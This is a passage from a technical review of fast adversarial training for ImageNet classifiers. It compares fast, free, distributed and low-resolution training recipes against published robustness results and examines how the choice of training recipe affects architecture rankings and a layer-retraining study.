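Progressive resizing saved little time. If all 15 epochs had run at the speed of the second phase, training would have taken 13.3 hours instead of 12.1. The small images in the first phase saved 3.3 hours, but the large ones in the third added 2.1. The technique could still be worthwhile, because the large images may well have raised the final accuracy, but it accounts for almost none of the advantage over free training.

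### How much of the speed-up comes from the attack

The published comparison between fast and free training uses mixed precision only for the fast method. Wong and colleagues also timed both methods in the same precision, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Comparison | Free-4 | Fast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours as published, mixed precision for fast training only | 52.2 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| Hours, mixed precision for both | 38.8 | 12.1 | 3.2 |
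| Hours, single precision for both | 52.2 | 14.6 | 3.6 |
| Epoch-equivalents | 92 | 30 | 3.1 |

When fast and free training both use mixed precision, the speed-up is 3.2, nearly all of it from using fewer passes. Each pass in the fast run took only about 4% less time on average, despite the small images at the start. The published speed-up is 1.35 times larger because free training was run in single precision.

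Free-4 visits each image 23 times with four passes per visit, while fast training visits it 15 times with two. The fewer passes per visit reduce the total by a factor of 2, and the shorter schedule reduces it by a further factor of about 1.5. Keeping the network robust with fewer passes is harder than cutting their number.

Wong and colleagues ran free training on the short schedule, which is a better test of what the attack contributes. With 30 epoch-equivalents each, free training reached 27.8% robust accuracy at 4/255 and fast training reached 30.2%. The full 92 epoch-equivalents of Free-4 gave 31.1%, so the short schedule lowered free training's robust accuracy by 3.3 points. With only 15 epoch-equivalents, free training reached 22.3%.

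The shorter schedule therefore accounts for most of the time saved. In the shorter run, the fast attack adds about 2.4 points of robust accuracy without changing the training time.

Better tuning of free training might reduce the 2.4-point difference, since Wong and colleagues designed the schedule for fast training. On CIFAR-10, where they tuned each method separately, the best maximum learning rate for free training was 0.04, a fifth of the rate for fast training. Free training updates the weights several times in a row on the same minibatch, which pushes them in similar directions and may be why it tolerates only small steps. If the same is true on ImageNet, the borrowed schedule's learning rate was probably too high. More generally, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that basic settings such as batch size and weight decay can matter more than the differences between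 adversarial training methods.

### Large batches and the learning rate

To train on many GPUs, researchers usually give each one a copy of the network and a share of the batch. Each GPU computes a gradient on its share. The GPUs then average their gradients and make the same weight update. A GPU works efficiently only if it has enough images to process, so the batch normally grows with the number of GPUs. An epoch of ImageNet takes 5,005 updates with a batch of 256 images, but only 313 with a batch of 4,096.

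With so few updates, each one has to move the weights further. The linear scaling rule, which Goyal and colleagues popularised in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch is k times as large. Suppose that ordinary training takes k steps with learning rate η and gradients g₁ to g_k. The weights then change by

−η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)

A single step on all k minibatches uses the average gradient, (g₁ + … + g_k)/k. With learning rate kη, it produces the same total change as k small steps with learning rate η, provided the gradients would have stayed nearly constant over those steps. This assumption is poor at the start of training, when the weights change quickly. The usual solution is warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first few epochs.

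The rule works only up to a point. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Large Batch Size Training of Neural Networks with Adversarial Training*, report that Goyal and colleagues preserved a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy for batches of up to 8,192 images. In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, with a small network called SqueezeNext and a fixed number of epochs, the limit was much lower:

| Images per update | Updates | Clean accuracy, baseline | Clean accuracy, Goyal and colleagues' method |
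|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 78,125 | 92.0% | – |
| 2,048 | 4,882 | 83.2% | 90.4% |
| 8,192 | 1,220 | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| 16,384 | 610 | 47.8% | 32.6% |

With batches of 2,048 images, the method recovered most of the lost accuracy, but with batches of 16,384 it made the result worse. A step 128 times as long evidently can't replace 128 separate steps, because the gradient changes along the way.

Another common explanation for the worse results is that training with large batches may settle in sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and the noise may push the weights out of such minima, but large batches average it away. As a function of the weights, the loss on new images differs slightly from the loss on the training images, and this mismatch does more damage in a sharp minimum than in a flat one. Yao and colleagues found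 higher curvature after large-batch training, which fits this account, but they also say that nobody fully understands the effect. The table can't separate the two explanations, because larger batches also meant fewer updates.

Early adversarial training on ImageNet used batches smaller than the 8,192-image limit. Kannan and colleagues used 1,600 images per update, and Xie and colleagues used 4,096, with 32 on each of 128 GPUs. Balaji and colleagues used warm-up and scaled the learning rate linearly with batch size, from a base of 0.1 for 256 images. With 32 images per GPU, their starting learning rate was 0.8 on 64 GPUs and 1.6 on 128.

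### Distributed adversarial training

Adversarial training is well suited to splitting a batch across processors because each processor can attack its own images without exchanging data. The processors communicate only once per update, to average the weight gradients, regardless of the number of attack steps. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, tested how speed and robustness change as the batch grows.

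To limit the loss of accuracy, they gave each layer its own learning rate. If wᵢ is the weights of layer i and uᵢ is the direction in which the optimiser would move them, the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · min(‖wᵢ‖, 10) · uᵢ / ‖uᵢ‖

Dividing by the length of uᵢ removes the effect of the gradient's size. Each layer moves by a fixed fraction η of the length of its own weights, up to a cap. With η at 0.01, a layer whose weights have length 5 moves by 0.05. If the whole network shared one learning rate, a rate high enough for a layer with small gradients could disrupt a layer with large gradients.

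The table gives averages over three runs of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 30 epochs with a perturbation limit of 2/255. The six-GPU runs used 512 images per update, and the 36-GPU runs used 3,072.

| Training | GPUs | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch | Seconds spent on communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-4 | 6 | 62.7% | 40.4% | 37.5% | 6,022 | – |
| PGD-4, one learning rate | 36 | 57.1% | 34.0% | 31.0% | 1,932 | 865 |
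| PGD-4, layer-wise rates | 36 | 63.8% | 38.5% | 36.0% | 1,960 | 898 |
| Fast | 6 | 59.0% | 40.8% | 37.2% | 1,544 | – |
| Fast, one learning rate | 36 | 55.0% | 35.0% | 32.2% | 1,080 | 863 |
| Fast, layer-wise rates | 36 | 58.0% | 40.3% | 36.0% | 1,109 | 859 |

With a single learning rate for all layers, the larger batch lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 6.5 points for PGD training and 5.0 points for fast training. Layer-wise learning rates reduced these losses to 1.4 and 1.2 points.

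Using six times as many GPUs made training much less than six times as fast. PGD training ran 3.1 times as fast, which cut a 30-epoch run from 50 hours to 16 but raised its GPU-hours from about 300 to 590. Fast training ran only 1.4 times as fast, and its GPU-hours rose from 77 to 333. Distributing training helps less when the attack needs less computation, because communication then takes up more of each epoch. Communication took almost the same time for both methods, but it was 46% of an epoch of PGD training and 77% of an epoch of fast training.

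The slow one-gigabit-per-second network between the machines caused most of this loss. On a high-performance cluster with much faster connections, communication took 15 seconds per epoch. If the rest of the work took as long as before, both methods would run almost six times as fast as on six GPUs.

Sending less data was not a good alternative. Zhang and colleagues rounded each number in the transmitted gradients to 8 bits instead of 32. They stress that PGD training lost only 0.55 points of robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy fell from 63.8% to 56.5%, and communication still took 592 seconds. Fast training lost about 4 points of robust accuracy and 8 of clean accuracy.

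Zhang and colleagues also prove that their method converges. Their bound on the average squared gradient of the training objective is proportional to

1/√T + σ/√(MB) + min(d/4ᵇ, √d/2ᵇ) + e

for T updates, M workers with B images each, gradient noise σ, d weights and b bits per transmitted number. The last term, e, measures how far the attack falls short of the worst perturbation, and longer training doesn't reduce it. The proof assumes that the loss curves downwards everywhere in the permitted region, so that each image has a single worst perturbation. Deep networks generally don't satisfy this condition, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

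The two savings were also hard to combine. The cyclic learning rate was too sensitive with larger batches, so Zhang and colleagues went back to cutting the rate in steps and used early stopping. Robust accuracy varied between runs by about 1.5 points with distributed fast training, compared with about 0.5 points with distributed PGD training.

The six-GPU runs are useful for another reason. They compare fast training with multi-step training on full ImageNet for the same number of epochs, which Wong and colleagues did not do. The two methods were almost equally robust, with fast training 0.3 points behind under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower, but it took only a quarter of the time. (The K + 1 rule predicts two fifths, so the fast run probably used other savings as well.)

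Training with a single attack step seems to reduce clean accuracy more than robustness at a perturbation limit of 2/255. This may not hold at 4/255, where single-step training works less well. The training settings may also not have been ideal, since Wong and colleagues' fast network reached 43.4% accuracy at 2/255 against the stronger PGD-50 attack after half as many epochs.

### Running the attack and the weight update at the same time

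Adding processors can't shorten adversarial training indefinitely. Even if every image had its own GPU, the attack would have to finish before the weight update could begin, so single-step training would still take twice as long per update as ordinary training. *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit by computing each perturbation one update early.

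In Liu and colleagues' method, some processors compute the weight gradient for the current minibatch while others use the same weights to compute adversarial perturbations for the next one. By the time the network trains on those perturbations, its weights have changed once, so the attack is slightly out of date. Free training works despite a similar mismatch, but it saves computation because each gradient computation updates both the weights and the perturbations. Liu and colleagues' method performs as many passes as sequential training and saves only elapsed time.

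Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs on Google's TPUs, with about 32,000 images per update, took 622 seconds with ordinary training, 1,191 seconds with sequential single-step adversarial training and 677 seconds with the concurrent version. The two adversarial versions had the same clean accuracy, to a tenth of a percentage point, at each of the seven batch sizes from about 1,000 to 96,000.

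Liu and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm done by old weights. If L measures how quickly the image gradient changes with the weights, μ how sharply the loss curves within the permitted region, and G the largest weight gradient, then a delay of τ updates with learning rate η moves the worst perturbation by at most

(L/μ) · η · τ · G

A delay of one update is therefore harmless if the learning rate is low. Large batches need high learning rates, so the delay is most likely to cause harm in the setting the method was designed for, which makes the unchanged accuracies reassuring. Kannan and colleagues had more trouble with old weights, but their workers used them to compute the weight gradients themselves, and an outdated gradient may push the network in the wrong direction. An image with an outdated perturbation is still a valid training image.

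Liu and colleagues sought higher clean accuracy at very large batch sizes, not robustness. They trained on clean and adversarial images together, using the attack as data augmentation. At 96,000 images per update, this raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%, while a standard augmentation method gave no improvement. These clean-accuracy results don't show whether the concurrent attack produces networks as robust as those from sequential training.

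In 2018, Yao and colleagues used adversarial training to make large-batch training effective. Their method measures the curvature of the loss after each epoch and enlarges the batch when the curvature has fallen. It also adds FGSM images early in training to steer the weights away from sharp minima. A ResNet-18 trained this way on ImageNet reached 70.2% clean accuracy with 66,393 weight updates, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training with 450,000.

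The adversarial images contributed little to this result, since the same batch schedule reached 70.15% without them, 0.09 points less. The saving on ImageNet came from adapting the batch size.

### Attacking only part of the data

Attacking fewer images also reduces computation. Kurakin and colleagues (2016) attacked half of each minibatch, and *Ignition Phase* (2025) skips the attack in the first epochs. Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, attack only the images that are easiest to misclassify.

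Every four epochs, the method crudely alters each training image by adding random noise of up to 60 units per colour value and drawing a few random lines across it. It does this three times and selects the images whose predicted class changes, which make up 30% to 40% of the training set. Every third update uses adversarial versions of selected images, and the other updates use clean images from the whole set. The idea is that training on images near a class boundary improves robustness most.

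With free training on ImageNet, this reduced training time from 64.1 to 53.5 hours on four V100s, and robust accuracy at 2/255 fell from 83.5% to 81.8%. Both accuracies are top-5, meaning a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five, so they aren't comparable with the other robust accuracies for ImageNet given here. Gupta and Narayan also don't name the attack they used to measure them.

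The source of the 10.6-hour saving is unclear. In free training, the attack reuses the pass that updates the weights, so leaving an image unattacked saves almost no time.

Gupta and Narayan report that their method halved FGSM training time on CIFAR-10, from 49.7 to 25.1 hours. The reduction in passes would explain a saving of only less than 10%. FGSM training takes two passes per image. If only every third update includes an attack, the average falls to 1.33, but selecting the images takes six extra evaluations every four epochs, which adds roughly half a pass per image per epoch. The total would be about 1.8 passes.

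Their numbers would make sense if the baseline had used seven attack steps. The average would then fall from 8 passes to about 3.8, which is close to the reported speed-up, and Gupta and Narayan do say that FGSM training takes eight to nine times as long as ordinary training on datasets like CIFAR-10. Selecting images could therefore save a lot of time in multi-step training, where each attack takes a lot of computation, but it can save little in free and fast training because the attack is a small part of the work.

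## Accelerated training in later ImageNet models, and what it gives up

Fast adversarial training saves computation but loses some accuracy. RobustBench gives a fair estimate of how much accuracy is lost, because its ImageNet ranking tests every network with AutoAttack at 4/255 on the same 5,000 validation images.

### The fast ResNet-50 on RobustBench

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the fast-trained ResNet-50 by Wong and colleagues, two ResNet-50s from multi-step training, and a smaller ResNet-18 that Salman and colleagues trained the same way as their ResNet-50.

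| Network | Training | Epoch-equivalents | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Robust share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fast, Wong and colleagues | 30 | 55.6% | 26.2% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | Multi-step, Engstrom and colleagues | unknown | 62.6% | 29.2% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD-3, Salman and colleagues | 360 | 64.0% | 35.0% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD-3, Salman and colleagues | 360 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 48% |

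The fast network is 3.0 points less robust than Engstrom and colleagues' network and 8.7 points less robust than Salman and colleagues'. It is about as robust as the ResNet-18, so at worst fast training reduces robustness roughly as much as replacing a ResNet-50 with a much smaller network does.

AutoAttack breaks the same share of correctly classified images in the fast network as in Engstrom and colleagues' network, so their lead comes entirely from higher clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues' network has higher clean accuracy than the fast network and also withstands the attack on a larger share of the images it classifies correctly. If the fast network had their clean accuracy and still withstood the attack on 47% of correctly classified images, it would score about 30%, so clean accuracy accounts for a little under half of their 8.7-point lead.

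Wong and colleagues measured 30.2% robust accuracy using PGD-50 with ten restarts, and AutoAttack lowered that by 3.9 points. The 5,000 images are not unusually hard, since the network's clean accuracy on them is almost the same as on the full validation set. The drop is also not specific to fast training, since Engstrom and colleagues' network lost a similar 4.2 points, and *RobustBench* notes that AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than almost all the original evaluations.

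The 8.7-point gap combines the effects of a weaker attack (one step instead of three) and a much shorter schedule (15 epochs instead of 90). The schedule is probably the larger cause, because fast training was only 0.3 points behind PGD-4 in Zhang and colleagues' runs of equal length at 2/255. At 4/255, the weaker attack may matter more.

### Better starting points instead of more attack steps

Later networks score far higher, even though they were trained with only two or three attack steps. Their gains came from newer architectures, larger size, better starting weights and stronger augmentation.

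Vision transformers (ViTs) and ConvNeXts dominate the later results. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and computes each patch's features using those of all the others. A ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, like a ResNet, with a more modern design. Smaller design choices matter too. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) found that activation functions without a sharp corner make ImageNet networks more robust.

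Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, started adversarial training from networks that had already been trained normally on ImageNet. These networks are not robust at first, but their low loss on clean images makes the early stages of adversarial training much easier. Training used a two-step APGD attack. After 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt they used, reached 41.6% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 37.1% without the pretrained weights. Starting from weights trained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset brought no further benefit.

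Starting from a trained network also made it possible to use heavy augmentation, which includes mixing pairs of training images and erasing parts of them. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), Debenedetti and colleagues had recommended only light augmentation, together with a large weight decay and a perturbation limit that rises gradually at the start. They had found that heavy augmentation made ConvNeXt training diverge. Singh and colleagues had the same problem when they started from random weights, but not from a trained network. With heavy augmentation, their ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5%.

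Singh and colleagues also modified the first layers of their networks. No trained weights existed for the modified versions, so they had to train each one normally for 100 epochs before starting adversarial training.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) used long training, with three attack steps for 300 epochs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), includes a comparison that is the source for both this recipe and that of RobArch-L, the largest of Peng and colleagues' final networks. The epoch-equivalents in the next table follow from the K + 1 rule and exclude any ordinary training beforehand.

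| Network | Source | Attack steps | Epochs | Epoch-equivalents | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | Peng and colleagues | 3 | 100 | 400 | 73.5% | 48.9% |
| Modified ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 2 | 50 | 150 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| Modified ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 2 | 300 | 900 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| Modified ConvNeXt-L | Singh and colleagues | 2 | 100 | 300 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
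| ConvNeXt-L | *A Comprehensive Study* | 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L | *A Comprehensive Study* | 3 | 300 | 1,200 | 78.9% | 59.6% |

Training the modified ConvNeXt-T for six times as many epochs raised its robust accuracy by only 2 points. The 50-epoch version scored 12.5 points higher than Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 and took less than half as many passes. It took fewer passes even with the 100 epochs of ordinary training included. It has about 29 million weights, slightly more than a ResNet-50. Much of the fast ResNet-50's low score is therefore due to its recipe and architecture, not to a general limit on training with few passes.

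The two ConvNeXt-L networks differ by 0.8 points, although one took four times as many passes. Wang and colleagues list three attack steps for Singh and colleagues' networks, but Singh and colleagues report two, so the comparison overstates the computation for those networks by a third. Epoch-equivalents are comparable only between networks of the same size, because a pass through a large network takes far more computation than a pass through a ResNet-50.

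### Low-resolution pre-training

Wang and colleagues made large networks affordable by doing most of the training on small images with a weak attack. Their standard recipe for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, has two stages:

1. Shrink the photographs to 112 by 112 pixels and train for 200 epochs with one attack step of 4/255. Each image has 49 patches instead of the usual 196, so a pass takes about a quarter of the computation.
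2. Return to 224 by 224 pixels and continue for a short time with three attack steps of 4/255.

The first stage runs for 200 epochs with two passes per image, each at a quarter of the usual computation, which equals 200 × 2 × ¼ = 100 full-size epoch-equivalents. Wang and colleagues give the length of the second stage as 20 epochs in one place and 38.4 million images, or 30 epochs, in another. At four passes per image, this stage adds 80 or 120 epoch-equivalents, for a total of 180 or 220. Training on full-size images for 200 epochs with three attack steps would take 800, about four times the two-stage total.

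Wong and colleagues had also begun with small images, but for only 6 of their 15 epochs.

They varied each part of the recipe separately. The table is for a second stage of 20 epochs, with robust accuracy measured using PGD-20 at 4/255.

| First stage | Second stage | Epoch-equivalents | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, 1 step | 3 steps | 480 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
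| 112 pixels, 1 step | none | 100 | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | 1 step | 140 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | 3 steps | 180 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, 3 steps | 3 steps | 280 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

The second stage is essential, since it raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points. Spending the same computation on a longer first stage gave much worse results. A stronger attack in the first stage did not improve robustness and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

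Using small images in the first stage lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Other ways of reducing the number of patches were worse. With the same computation, robust accuracy was 49.3% when the network was given only one large block of each photograph and 46.5% when it was given a random quarter of the patches. Wang and colleagues suggest that shrinking the images works best because it loses the least information.

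The network in the third row never trained with more than one attack step. It was only 1.9 points less robust than the network trained with three steps in the second stage, and its clean accuracy was 2.0 points higher. Its robust accuracy also shows that it did not collapse. This is one of the few controlled comparisons between one and several attack steps on full ImageNet at 4/255, and it supports the view that the short schedule hurt the fast ResNet-50 more than the weak attack did.

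AutoAttack might show a larger difference. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao found six single-step methods that beat PGD training with weight averaging by 0.5 to 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trailed it by roughly 0.4 to 1 point under AutoAttack. Evaluating with PGD can therefore overstate the robustness of single-step training enough to reverse a close comparison.

Low-resolution training doesn't suit every architecture. A Swin transformer restricts attention to windows, commonly seven by seven positions. With 112-pixel images, its last stage has only three by three positions, which is smaller than one window. Wang and colleagues could not train the Swin transformer effectively without changing its architecture, so they left it out.

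### The use of savings for larger networks and datasets

Wang and colleagues used most of the saved computation for larger networks, more data and longer training. On ImageNet alone, increasing network size soon brought little benefit. ViT-L, the next size up from ViT-B, raised PGD-20 accuracy from 52.5% to 54.7%, but the still larger ViT-H reached only 54.9% with more than three times ViT-L's computation. With ImageNet-21K added and a longer schedule, ViT-L reached 58.3% and ViT-H 60.5%. Large networks seem to benefit from their size only when trained on more varied images.

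The largest network, ViT-g, has about a billion weights and was trained mainly on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion images from the web. These images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each image with its caption, and the attack changes the image to make the match worse. A fixed text network, trained beforehand, turns the captions into numbers.

Most of ViT-g's training used images 84 pixels square. With patches 14 pixels wide, each image had 36 patches, compared with 256 at 224 pixels. After 5.12 billion of these small images, ViT-g trained on 38.4 million images at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

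This took about 12 times as much computation as the Swin-L that scored 59.6%. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more again. They put the training time for networks of this class at thousands of GPU-days or TPU-days. Acceleration made the result possible, but only for a group with access to a large cluster.

The 71.0% is not directly comparable with scores from training on ImageNet alone. ViT-g was trained on about a thousand times as many different images, and its training set may include some of ImageNet's validation images, since both came from the web. Higher resolution probably also raised the score. The score of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L rose from 57.7% to 59.4% when they tested it on 320-pixel rather than 224-pixel images. This surprised them because a larger image gives the attacker more values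 to change.

In 2026, the 30 robust networks in *VanillaBench* had AutoAttack accuracies of up to 64%, more than twice the fast ResNet-50's 26.2%. A fast-trained ResNet-50 can still be useful in an experiment, but it no longer represents what adversarial training can achieve on ImageNet.

### Whether rankings survive a change of recipe

In a study that compares architectures or design choices, fast training only has to rank the candidates correctly. The ranking can be wrong if fast training reduces the robustness of some candidates more than others, for example because larger networks need longer training or because some architectures are more prone to catastrophic overfitting.

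Testing this directly would require training the same networks on ImageNet with both a fast and a slow recipe. Singh and colleagues came close to doing this. They kept the two-step attack and improved the rest of the recipe in stages, for architectures of similar size. They also compared two designs for the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, while a convolutional stem shrinks it gradually with small filters. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, and each row includes the changes from the rows above.

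| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from a trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The convolutional stem made both architectures, and a hybrid of the two, more robust under every recipe, in all 12 comparisons. For ConvNeXt-T, the gain was consistent but only 0.5 to 1.0 points, about the size of the sampling error on 5,000 images. Testing the stem with only the recipe that used the least compute would have led to the same conclusion.

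The comparison between ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S is less stable. With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T led by 3.2 points under the first recipe, trailed by 2.1 under the second, and led again by 3.5 under the third. Heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T by about 5 points but did not help ViT-S in 50 epochs. The longer schedule then helped ViT-S about twice as much as it helped ConvNeXt-T. A short recipe can therefore make a transformer look worse than it would after longer training.

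Wang and colleagues found that the robustness ranking of two architectures also reversed with scale. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than ViT-B. With larger versions of both models and 400 million additional web images, the ViT was 3.7 points more robust.

These experiments changed the starting weights, augmentation, schedule and data, but not the number of attack steps, so they don't show directly how single-step training affects a ranking. But they show that leads of 2 or 3 points between different kinds of architecture can disappear when the training recipe changes. The 20 ResNet-50 variants in Peng and colleagues' main comparison spanned 6.7 points, so many of them were within 2 or 3 points of each other. However, because they all modified the same architecture, comparing them is more like the comparison between stems than one between different kinds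 of architecture.

A test that takes less compute can rank two options correctly but exaggerate the difference between them. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, networks that had trained only at 160 and 112 pixels differed by 3.9 points in robust accuracy. After the second stage, the same option was still ahead, but by 1.4 points.

RobArch-L, which came out of Peng and colleagues' search, also did well with slower training, which is indirect evidence that fast training works for screening designs. It is unknown whether fast training also rejected designs that would have done even better, because such a search retrains only the designs it selects. Retraining a few of the rejected designs would help to answer this.

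Published networks cannot replace such a test. Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L, appears four times in Croce and colleagues' list, with AutoAttack accuracies from 38.3% to 56.2%. This 18-point range is larger than most differences between architectures in the list.

### The block-retraining study

Siddiqui and Breuel's study of which layers make a network robust is a useful test case because its ImageNet results rely on fast training.

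They divided each network into six modules, from the first layers to the final classifier. Starting from a trained network, they chose a cut-off, reset all the modules on one side of it to random weights and retrained them while keeping the rest fixed. They did this in two directions, retraining part of an ordinary network on adversarial images and part of a robust network on clean images. With two directions, two sides and several cut-offs, each architecture needs around 20 runs.

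On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks became robust only if adversarial retraining included the early modules. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. In a finer-grained test on a ResNet-18, almost all the benefit came from the first seven layers, and the first layer gave the largest single gain.

Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the features that clean and adversarial images produce inside a network. In an ordinary network, the two sets of features already differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth, whereas in an adversarially trained network they largely coincided. This supports the idea that vulnerability begins in the early layers, because by the later layers of an ordinary network, the features of adversarial images no longer resemble those of any normal image.

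On ImageNet, retraining only the later modules again gave poor robustness, but the middle modules mattered much more than on CIFAR-10. The evidence that retraining the early layers is necessary is consistent across the datasets, but Siddiqui and Breuel go too far in concluding that it is "both necessary and sufficient." They themselves explain the ImageNet results by saying that the first modules are not sufficient there, partly because most of the network's weights are in later modules.

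The evidence that robust early layers are necessary probably doesn't depend on fast training, since the same pattern appeared with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, across four architectures. The effect is also large, so a training recipe that lowers robust accuracy by several points is unlikely to hide or create it.

The finding that the middle layers matter more is less certain. The ImageNet evidence comes from one architecture, a ResNet-50, and one training method, as Siddiqui and Breuel acknowledge. Other training settings also differed between the datasets.

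Catastrophic overfitting could produce the same result. If retraining only the early modules with a single-step attack caused a collapse, the network would do badly under the PGD-200 test. Early modules alone would then seem unable to make an ImageNet network robust, even though the real cause was the training attack. Accuracy under a one-step attack could separate the two explanations, since it stays high after a collapse but should be low if the retrained layers can't resist attacks.

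A collapse is also harder to rule out here than for Wong and colleagues' network, because Siddiqui and Breuel used a much longer schedule than the 15-epoch one. They lowered the learning rate after epochs 30, 60 and 90, so each run lasted more than 90 epochs and took over 180 epoch-equivalents. With a schedule this long, the single-step attack saves relatively little, since PGD-2 would have taken three passes per image instead of two, or 50% more computation.

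Repeating the Imagenette experiments with fast training would be a check that needs less compute. At 300 epochs, each network would need about 5.7 million passes, less than five ImageNet epoch-equivalents. If the middle modules became more important there too, the training method would be a likely cause of the shift. If they didn't, the larger dataset would be a more plausible explanation, which a few PGD-2 runs on ImageNet at the most informative cut-offs could confirm.
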